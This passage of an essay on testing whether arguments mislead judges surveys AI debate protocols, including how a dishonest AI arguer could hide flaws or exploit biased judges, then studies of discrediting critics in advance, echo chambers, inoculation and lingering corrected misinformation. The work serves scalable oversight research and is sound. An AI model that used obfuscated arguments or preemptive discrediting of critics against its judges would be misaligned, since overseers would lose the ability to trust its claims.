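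The main drawback, however, is that the arguer must write out the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, for a large computer program, the arguer would need documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible criticism. This is impossible when the version of the argument that people can follow has a billion steps.

The judge's reading time is less of a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* comes to only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads fewer bits can't reach every part of the input, and the answer may depend on any part. Randomly choosing what to read saves at most about three bits.

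The 20-bit figure measures how much of the debate the judge reads, whereas doubly-efficient debate counts how often a human has to make a judgement. Both numbers can be small, but the 20-bit result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open what happens with weaker ones.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the critic a different job. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

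1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for getting from their answers to the answer for the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains points if his new probabilities imply an error in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
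5. Alice picks one subclaim and they repeat the procedure on it. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim directly.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she does the same again, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. Alice's score is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Bob's estimates already account for his not knowing where it is, and Alice can't correct them because she doesn't know either.

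If Alice is honest, Bob gains nothing by doubting her. If he denies a true claim and keeps giving false probabilities, the human judge contradicts him in the last round. If he starts telling the truth before then, his new probabilities conflict with his old ones. The points at stake grow with every round, so he loses more when he is caught than he gained before.

To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose instead that a true conclusion requires 100 independent steps to all be correct. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely. Alice knows that 37% is far too low, but Bob's estimate for any single step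 is off by only one percentage point.

The protocol doesn't need stability to be sound. If Alice offers an unstable argument for a false claim, Bob can still keep her from gaining by it. Instability hurts honest arguers, who may lose with a correct but unstable argument.

Bob also needs a lot of computing power if each claim has many subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

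### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. In its example, an AI system has done a piece of social science, and Alice defends one of the system's claims. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a 26% chance of finding a false one. With ten such picks, he has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

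If Alice relies on only 50 papers, a single false one destroys the majority, but Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive. If a calculation confirms this, Alice loses without anybody checking a paper.

| Papers Alice counts | False ones if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
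| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | at least 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, a measure that computer scientists already used to study how many facts one must look up to verify an answer. Call a set of subclaims decisive if the conclusion would change when all of Alice's answers in the set are reversed. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that every decisive set has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total with which he can do this:

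ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every decisive set B.

When Alice counts 66 papers, any 17 of them form a decisive set, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When she counts 50, each paper is decisive alone and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Likewise, an argument with n steps that must all be correct has a sensitivity of n.

Bob also uses these weights to choose what to check, picking a subclaim at random with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form a decisive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. To do this, he needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know whether any particular subclaim is true.

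Whether a paper is correct may itself need an argument, so a debate usually has several levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply what she said about the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
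4. After d levels, the human judge checks the subclaim they have reached.

A lie at one level forces Alice to lie at the next, and Bob follows the lie with probability at least 1/ρ each time. One run therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 190 runs catch her about 95% of the time. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, endpoints. In general, the work is about ρ^d instead of q^d. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q and the work is not reduced.

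### Why better rules won't remove the limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if a checker can learn about human judgement only by asking about one question at a time. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each endpoint raises a different question. If the checker asks m questions, its probability of accepting a true claim can exceed its probability of accepting a suitably chosen false one by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95% of the time, it needs at least 0.9ρ^d questions, or 58 when ρ = 4 and d = 3.

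The proof shows that a checker who asks too few questions must leave some decisive set of endpoints mostly unexamined, and that set may contain the errors. Seeing the whole tree or having an honest Bob doesn't help. The 58 questions include any that Bob answers from his own knowledge of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore use very few human judgements, because Bob does the rest of the checking.

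In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a similar limit in a setting with no opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and ask what a judge can do with a single system that may be lying. If a calculation's result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong, the judge can verify it with spot checks. Earlier work shows that when the result depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all. Their method requires the full calculation to be specified in advance, whereas Alice can split up her claims as the debate proceeds.

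### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 and 2026 protocols handle the same class of problems, but their guarantees differ. The 2025 guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions. It can ensure that a well-trained Alice answers, say, 95% of them correctly, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The 2026 guarantee holds for each question separately. A good average may be enough for developers training a system, but the critic test has to classify one particular argument, so it needs the 2026 guarantee.

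The protocols also differ in what they require of Bob. In the 2025 protocol, Bob has a good strategy against any given strategy of Alice's, but he may need a new one whenever she changes hers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In training, Bob would need several rounds of improvement for each of Alice's. In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each player whatever the other does. Bob can use the same weights against every liar, and Alice can answer truthfully whoever the critic is.

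### What if the judge makes mistakes?

All three protocols represent human judgement with an oracle, and their guarantees concern what follows from the oracle's answers. Doubly-efficient debate allows those answers to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions.

Even random errors can matter. Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of the endpoints in the three-level debate. Over 190 runs, an honest Alice would lose about four because of these errors, while a dishonest one might lose about seven in total. A single loss would no longer prove that she had lied, although many more runs could still distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one. If the errors are systematic, more runs may not help, because a dishonest Alice can build her argument around them.

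In the discussion of the 2025 protocol, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always rate unpleasant claims as improbable. He thought Bob would lose, since Alice writes the subclaims and can force him to contradict either the human judge or himself. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for examining the whole tree of questions. If people's answers are so biased that even the full examination would mislead them, the shortcut will too. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but called this a big issue that needs more work. He worried, for example, about AI systems doing safety research, because "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

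Wrong verdicts can do even more damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts. In the problems it constructs, debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least a constant multiple of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. The constructed problems are worst cases, and nobody has measured whether real debate training is as fragile.

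The same work raises doubts about the rules. A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that debaters will discover it. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that debaters can never learn to solve as opponents, but would learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated. But cooperation assumes that both debaters want the right answer, so it isn't a simple remedy.

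### How many true claims have a stable argument?

Completeness protects an honest arguer only if a stable argument exists and the arguer can find it. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have such an argument. Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the obfuscated arguments problem is. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with.

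Jacob Pfau asked why the result wasn't more significant, given that dishonest arguments no longer benefit the debater who makes them, even when they are obfuscated. Barnes answered that soundness had never been the difficulty, because a judge can always get it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, but the new protocol rejects many of both.

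Barnes read the 2025 definition of stability as requiring the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in any subclaim. This excludes any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The current definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so a short proof can qualify, but checking a long one takes as much work as a full search.

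Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and to collect problems designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect such arguments. Barnes recommended well-trained judges who study each case in depth, and a high standard of success. She argued that experiments should test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a comparison group by a statistically significant margin.

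Brown-Cohen and Irving also point out that an arguer can make an unstable argument stable by supplying enough independent evidence for each step. As with juries, the benefit disappears if the pieces of evidence share the same errors. Three witnesses who repeat the same newspaper story are no better than one, but they make the argument look stronger than it is. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so a dishonest arguer could present such evidence as independent.

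For some questions, it is unclear what would count as independent evidence. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence of that would be.

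Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory still assumes both have the same knowledge and similar ability. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning would help, but the two models would still have to be similar.

### Using sensitivity in the critic test

These results make the critic test dependable for arguments that tolerate small errors, provided the judge can settle the final questions. The critic then doesn't have to know where the flaw is. Whoever runs the test can calculate how likely random checks were to miss a flaw, and therefore how strongly finding none supports the argument.

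The test should label sensitive arguments "undecided" and report their sensitivity, whereas under the 2026 protocol Alice loses if she exceeds the limit. With a limit of 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. If exactly 60 are correct and support her claim, she has a real majority but still loses. For training, this may be a reasonable way to encourage sturdier arguments. But it would be wrong to call her argument misleading when nobody has shown that anything in it is false.

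Testers should limit ρ^d, the sensitivity of each split compounded over all d levels, not just ρ at each step. In the dispute over whether RSA-2048 is prime, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but there are about 1,000 levels of splits, so settling it would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ debates, far too many to run.

The honest side's proof that RSA-2048 is not prime also fails if one of its steps is wrong, but a computer can check every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would leave out long chains of informal reasoning in which every step matters but a computer can't check the steps, such as many legal and philosophical arguments, so the critic still has to find the flaw in those.

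## What if the deceiver discredits critics in advance?

A critic who finds the flaw in an argument must still get the judge to take the objection seriously, and the arguer can make this harder before the critic speaks. In 1864, during a public quarrel with the Catholic priest John Henry Newman, the novelist Charles Kingsley said he was "in doubt and fear" about whatever Newman might write next. Fallacy Files' *Poisoning the Well* quotes Newman's complaint that Kingsley was trying "to poison by anticipation the public mind against me". Newman called this poisoning the wells, a phrase that alludes to the medieval slander that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning town wells. Readers who believed Kingsley would suspect a trick in anything Newman said to defend himself.

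Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, treats discrediting an opponent in advance as a violation of the opponent's right to argue a question both sides have agreed to discuss. The tactic also creates a problem for the critic test, because if the judge has learned to ignore the critic, even the best objection won't change the verdict and a misleading argument will pass.

### Evidential preemption

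*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a more general form of the tactic. A speaker makes a claim and warns that the listener will probably meet evidence against it, saying or implying that this evidence is misleading or already taken into account. The listener then sees little reason to reconsider when the evidence turns up. Begby calls the manipulative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming".

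One of Begby's examples, quoted in *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024), comes from the American commentator Bill O'Reilly. In 2015, O'Reilly said that wages had fallen under President Obama, that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, and that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly didn't say what was wrong with the recession explanation. But when his listeners later heard it from Obama, it would sound like an explanation O'Reilly had already considered and rejected. Begby calls this neutralization. In source discrediting, the speaker attacks the people who will object, as Kingsley did.

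Begby thinks that even a reasonable listener can be deceived. If you accept someone's word on a subject, you normally also trust them to have weighed the evidence properly. Their warning about critics is part of that assessment, so it's hard to accept the claim and reject the warning.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener is 80% sure that an argument is sound, and knows that critics object to 90% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones. Among 100 such arguments, critics would object to 8 of the 80 sound ones and 18 of the 20 unsound ones. If a critic objects to this one, the chance that it is sound is 8 in 26, or about 31%.

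Now suppose the arguer has convinced the listener that these critics object to 90% of sound arguments and 95% of unsound ones. The listener then expects objections to 72 sound arguments and 19 unsound ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the argument is sound only to 72 in 91, or about 79%.

| What the listener believes about the critics | Objections to 80 sound arguments | Objections to 20 unsound arguments | Chance the argument is sound after an objection |
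|---|---|---|---|
| The true rates | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| The arguer's false rates | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| Either set of rates, with equal probability | 40 | 18.5 | 68% |

The listener reasons correctly in all three rows. The only mistake in the second row is a false premise about the critics, which the arguer supplied. The third row shows that the warning has most of its effect even if the listener only half believes it.

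The objection also makes the warning more believable, because the arguer predicted the objection. An objection was 91% likely if the arguer's rates were right and 26% likely on the true rates. A listener who was 50% sure of the warning should be about 78% sure of it after the objection. If a critic then objects to a second argument like this one, the listener should be about 92% sure, as long as they never find out whether either argument was sound.

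This calculation uses only the fact that a critic objected. A critic who says that the figures on page 9 don't add up has also given the listener something to check, and a warning about the critic doesn't change those figures. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's job was to attack every solution, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that it objected. A warning that the critic attacks everything would have been true, but it should have made no difference to a judge who checked the objections.

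### Should a reasonable listener fall for it?

Butzer argues that neutralization gives a rational listener no new reason to ignore later objections. Suppose you ask a stranger for the time, and she says it is two o'clock but others may tell you it is four. You should immediately be less sure that it is two than if she hadn't mentioned the others, because the news that they disagree is itself evidence. When you later meet someone who says it is four, your confidence may not fall much further, but only because it has already fallen.

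Even an expert gains little by warning you about her critics in advance. If a professor of constitutional law tells you that people in bars will disagree with her about a court ruling, you can reasonably ignore them, but you would have trusted her over them without the warning. Telling you that other law professors will disagree would weaken her own case.

Butzer also discusses an objection by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Two equally good experts, Smith and Jones, each plan to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides whom you meet first. If the first warning could make it rational to dismiss the second expert, what you should believe would depend on the coin. Begby agrees that the warning doesn't justify dismissing the second expert in this case, but thinks it would if you had good reason to trust Smith and knew nothing about Jones. Butzer answers that learning about Jones's disagreement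 should still lower your confidence a little, as soon as Smith mentions it.

I find this convincing when someone only predicts that others will disagree. But Butzer deliberately sets source discrediting aside, and the arguer in the worked example also gives the listener information about the critics that, if true, would be a good reason to discount their objections.

### Communities that distrust outsiders

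Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes what happens when a whole community holds such beliefs about its critics. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear certain views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same news. Hearing those views can be enough to burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, people may often hear outside views but have learned to distrust the outsiders who express them. Members must share this distrust, among other beliefs, to belong.

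In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control all outsiders, who will call the group's members lunatics. When outsiders do, the prediction comes true, and the members have some reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism, and the rise from 50% to 78% in the worked example is a small case of it.

Many critics may persuade the listener no more than one would. At the true rates, two independent objections would lower the listener's confidence from 80% to about 5%. If the listener thinks the second critic is repeating the first, confidence stays at the 31% it reached after the first objection. Nguyen points out that conspiracy theories often present independent experts this way, for example by claiming that all climate scientists take their views from a single source. If the listener accepts the arguer's rates,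 even ten independent objections lower confidence only to about 70%.

Nguyen describes the members of an echo chamber as "surprisingly close to rational". An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them. Most of us depend on others for evidence we can't check. Even a climatologist who studies ice cores relies on statisticians, chemists and the people who programmed the analysis software. A listener who distrusts all these people has little evidence left.

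Nguyen's main real-world example is the radio host Rush Limbaugh, whom Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied. Limbaugh regularly attacked the mainstream media and gave his audience unflattering explanations of why others disagreed. Jamieson and Cappella found that his listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with opposing views. But people chose to listen to Limbaugh, and some may already have distrusted journalists, so experiments are better evidence of what a warning does.

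### Inoculation experiments

Psychologists have studied advance warnings since the early 1960s, mainly as a way to protect people from persuasion. William McGuire compared them to vaccines, as *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* explains. People first learn that someone may challenge one of their beliefs, then read a weak version of the challenge with a reply to it. This should help them resist a stronger challenge later. McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the belief that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. According to *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a meta-analysis of 54 cases found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than comparable people who had not been.

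A deceiver could use two of the findings. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports that the same meta-analysis suggests inoculation also works against objections it didn't mention. So a battery company that answers the weak complaint that it tested too few batteries may also protect itself against the serious complaint that it tested only the best ones. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* notes that simply raising and answering a counterargument can put people on their guard, so a tester who looked only for insults to critics would miss this tactic.

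Banas and Miller (2013) ran the experiment closest to the deceiver's tactic. They used a 40-minute clip from *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some participants first read a page-long essay that either corrected the film's facts or exposed its faulty logic. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect of 1.31 standard deviations for the factual essay and 0.91 for the one on logic. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.31 means about 90% of the people who read the factual essay ended up more sceptical of the theory than the average person who read neither essay.

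Banas and Miller also inoculated some participants against the inoculation by warning them that someone was about to try to change their beliefs. The accurate essays then had less effect, but it is unclear how much less. O'Mahony and colleagues call the remaining effect negligible in one place but say in another that the warning reduced the essays' effect only moderately. They also don't explain what their figure of 0.58 for this condition is measured against.

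In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) reused an essay from that study with 319 American and Finnish students, who then watched 30 minutes of the film. The essay worked in both countries, but the researchers did not repeat the warning against the essay. They also mention a study of climate change denial across 12 countries, in which inoculation gave almost no protection. The large effects found with *Loose Change* may therefore not apply to subjects people already have firm opinions about.

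### Honest warnings

All of these experiments except the warning against the essays used inoculation to protect people from false claims, which is called prebunking. Begby also stresses that evidential preemption can help people who couldn't sort through complicated evidence alone. A paediatrician can try to discredit a critic in advance and still be giving parents good advice. She may tell them, for example, that they will probably come across the film *Vaxxed*, and that its director, Andrew Wakefield, wrote a paper linking a vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted.

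Honest warnings can even attack the speaker's opponents in general terms. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an experiment in which researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, and then refuted the misinformation. This partly protected people when they met the misinformation later. A team including Biddlestone tested short videos about manipulation tactics, such as the use of fake experts, on 1,583 people and found that the videos made people better at spotting these tactics.

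A true warning about a dishonest source may fail. In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 720 participants, telling people about a European Union investigation which concluded that the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments were secretly spreading conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines. A second experiment, with 1,077 participants, used a similar message about climate change. The messages made people more likely to believe that someone was spreading the theories deliberately, but no less likely to believe the theories. A deceiver who slanders honest critics may sometimes fail in the same way, because people can accept that a source has bad motives and still believe what it says.

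The critic test therefore can't count an argument as misleading just because it comes with a warning about critics, since some critics do deserve distrust, like the ones that invented arithmetic errors. Applying the test also requires checking whether the verdict would change without the warning, and whether the warning is true.

### Repairing the definition

One repair is to imagine that the judge heard the critic before the warning, but this only helps if the order affects the judge. Order did affect people when Jolley and Douglas tested arguments about vaccine conspiracy theories. In the figures that O'Mahony and colleagues compiled, the rebuttal did better by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments when it came first. But a perfectly consistent judge who trusted the arguer would reach the same confidence in either order. The objection would lower this judge's confidence from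 80% to 31%, and the arguer's false rates would then raise it to 79%.

Leaving out the warning works better. The test is then whether the critic could reverse the verdict of a judge who heard only the argument. This is easy with an AI judge, since testers can run a second copy that never receives the warning. A person can't forget the warning on demand, so testers would need a similar group of people who haven't heard it, and would learn about the group rather than the individual.

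This repair also removes honest warnings. A parent who hadn't heard the paediatrician's warning might find *Vaxxed* convincing, and the paediatrician's sound argument would then count as misleading. She could give the warning in her reply to the film, but if the rules allow that, a deceiver can do the same. Begby's example of a warning given after the fact is "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?"

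Another repair is to let the critic answer the warning before raising the objection. The warning is itself an argument that these critics deserve distrust, so we can apply the critic test to it first. The paediatrician's warning should pass, because the retraction is on public record. The claim that critics object to 90% of sound arguments should fail if testers can show the judge how those critics performed on questions with known answers. The AI critics that Elasky and colleagues tested rejected between 1% and 16% of correct answers.

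This takes extra time and requires a record of the critics' past judgements, which many critics don't have. The rebuttal also has to be very successful. In the worked example, the listener's confidence in the warning has to fall below about 16% before the objection can bring confidence in the argument below 50%. A listener who accepts that the warning was false may still be influenced by it. A critic who defends their own honesty is in Newman's position, because the deceiver has already told the listener not to believe the critic.

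The critic could instead be someone the judge already trusts. Nguyen tells the story of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised him to be a leader of the white nationalist movement. At college, where almost everyone shunned him, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black gradually came to trust Stevenson, eventually left the movement, and spoke out against it. This kind of trust can take far longer to build than any experiment lasts. A friend may also know too little about the subject to find the flaw, but could still vouch for an expert who could.

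People can also stop trusting someone as soon as that person objects. Members of an online forum believed that a child trafficking ring connected to Hillary Clinton was operating from a pizza restaurant in Washington. One of them, Edgar Welch, forced his way in with a rifle to investigate, and found no captive children. Although Welch was one of their own, the other members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further evidence of the conspiracy.

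Testers can combine the repairs by first running the test with and without the warning. If the critic succeeds only without it, the warning is protecting the argument, and somebody the judge trusts should then present the evidence for and against the warning. If no such person exists, it is safer to record the result as "undecided" than as "not misleading".

None of this helps much when the judge distrusted the critics before hearing the argument. Nguyen imagines a teenager raised in an echo chamber who eagerly seeks new sources and checks each one against what she already believes. There is no single warning to leave out or rebut, because she learned whom to trust from her parents, her school and nearly everyone she knows. Nguyen thinks that to escape she would have to suspend all her beliefs and start again, giving every source an equal hearing, but she has no apparent reason to do so.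 Testers could try the argument on someone with a different upbringing, but because the definition is relative to a judge, they would learn only whether it misleads that person.

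## Does a refuted claim stop influencing people?

A judge may trust the critic, accept that a claim is false and reverse the verdict, yet still reason from that claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988), which Johnson and Seifert made famous in a 1994 paper. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), an early report of this work, describes giving 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later message, the same investigator says the closet was actually empty. Some students read this correction on the next page and others near the end of the booklet. A control group read from the start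 that the closet was empty. All the booklets also mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered questions. Ten of these required the students to infer something, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The final questions were about whether they had noticed a correction.

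Students who read the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for those who read the late correction and 1.3 for the control group. Yet everyone who read the late correction recalled it, as did 91% of those who read the immediate one, and excluding the students who forgot it did not change the pattern. Some readers in the control group thought of flammable materials unprompted, so the effect of the refuted claim is the difference between each correction group's average and the control group's.

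Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, also asked students directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13.1% of the 61 students named the paint and gas, although 64.5% referred to them at least once as if they had been there. These figures probably overstate the gap between what students believed and how they reasoned. They include students who never read a correction. The fire captain in the story also blames a short circuit in the closet, so a student who firmly believed the paint was there could still have answered "faulty wiring". Asking what was in the closet would have been a fairer test of that belief.

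### How large is the effect?

Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect than the original. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, and those who had read neither gave it 15.8. The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

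In two experiments from an earlier replication, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gave the control group a correction without the original claim. These people read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, and they referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim first. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that the correction had exposed the control group to the claim too. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may have worked, and that the remaining references may be ones people would have made anyway. The dispute matters for the critic test because critics usually have to state a claim to refute it, so a proper comparison group must hear neither the claim nor the refutation.

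*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined the results of 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much influence a claim keeps after it is corrected. It found a correlation of 0.05 in size, which just reached statistical significance and is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 54% of corrected people would hold attitudes more in line with the claim than the average person who never heard it.

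*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results on how far corrections reduce belief in the claim itself. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was 0.48 (a reduction of about 1.1 standard deviations) for claims invented for an experiment and only 0.14 (about 0.3 standard deviations) for real-world misinformation. Experiments like Johnson and Seifert's may therefore make refutation look easier than it is, because people have no stake in a fictional warehouse.

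Researchers disagree about whether corrections work at all for misinformation about science. In a 2025 comment, "Corrections are effective for science misinformation", Butler and colleagues criticised an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin, who responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The meta-analysis had pooled several kinds of experiment, including ones on debunking and ones on continued influence, which makes its average hard to interpret. A correction that removes 80% of a claim's influence is very effective compared with no correction, but it still leaves people more influenced by the claim than those who never heard it.

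The effect also varies widely between stories. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 50% and 81% of people who read about the warehouse fire acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false claim. For a story about a van crash, the range was 18% to 25%. The evidence about reputations is also mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read statements about a man called John, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Retracted statements did not consistently leave people with a worse impression of him.

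### What makes a correction work better?

The best-supported remedy is to deny the false explanation and offer another in its place. In their second 1993 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some of their 81 students evidence of arson (gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums).

| What students read | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
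| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| An empty closet from the start, and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone had almost no effect, but students who were also given another explanation, arson, reasoned much like those who never read about the paint. They still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the other students who had read about them. The experiment had no group that read the arson evidence without a denial, so it can't show how much the denial contributed.

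Explaining why a claim is wrong works better than merely retracting it, according to the review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, found that explaining why anyone made the claim also helps. They told some students that the warehouse had expected a delivery of paint and gas, but a truckers' strike had stopped it. Other students read an especially emphatic denial that anyone had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises. Bush and colleagues conclude that such insistence may make readers doubt the correction.

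Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim. In a debate, the most effective correction might therefore be a concession by the arguer. They also found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people heard it several times, or when time passed before the correction. In the warehouse experiment, an immediate correction worked no better than a late one, but both groups finished the booklet in one sitting, and a delay of a few pages may be too short to matter.

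Warning people about the continued influence effect helps somewhat. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), readers who learned about the effect in detail beforehand relied less on the retracted claim but still relied on it.

### Why does the claim linger?

One explanation is that people remember the correction but fail to retrieve it when they need it. A question about toxic fumes brings paint to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes effort. Ecker and colleagues cite findings that the effect is larger when people have heard the false claim more often, are older, or are questioned after a longer delay. The high recall in Johnson and Seifert's experiments doesn't rule this explanation out, because students who recalled the correction when asked about it may not have been thinking of it when they explained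 the fumes.

Another explanation is that people never fully revise their mental model of the event. The paint and gas account for the smoke, the explosions and the fumes, and removing them leaves these details unexplained. This would explain why a replacement works so well. It also fits another result from 1993, which suggests that a claim has to explain something before it influences people's reasoning. When students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, most could recall this later, but they made only 1.13 inferences involving such materials.

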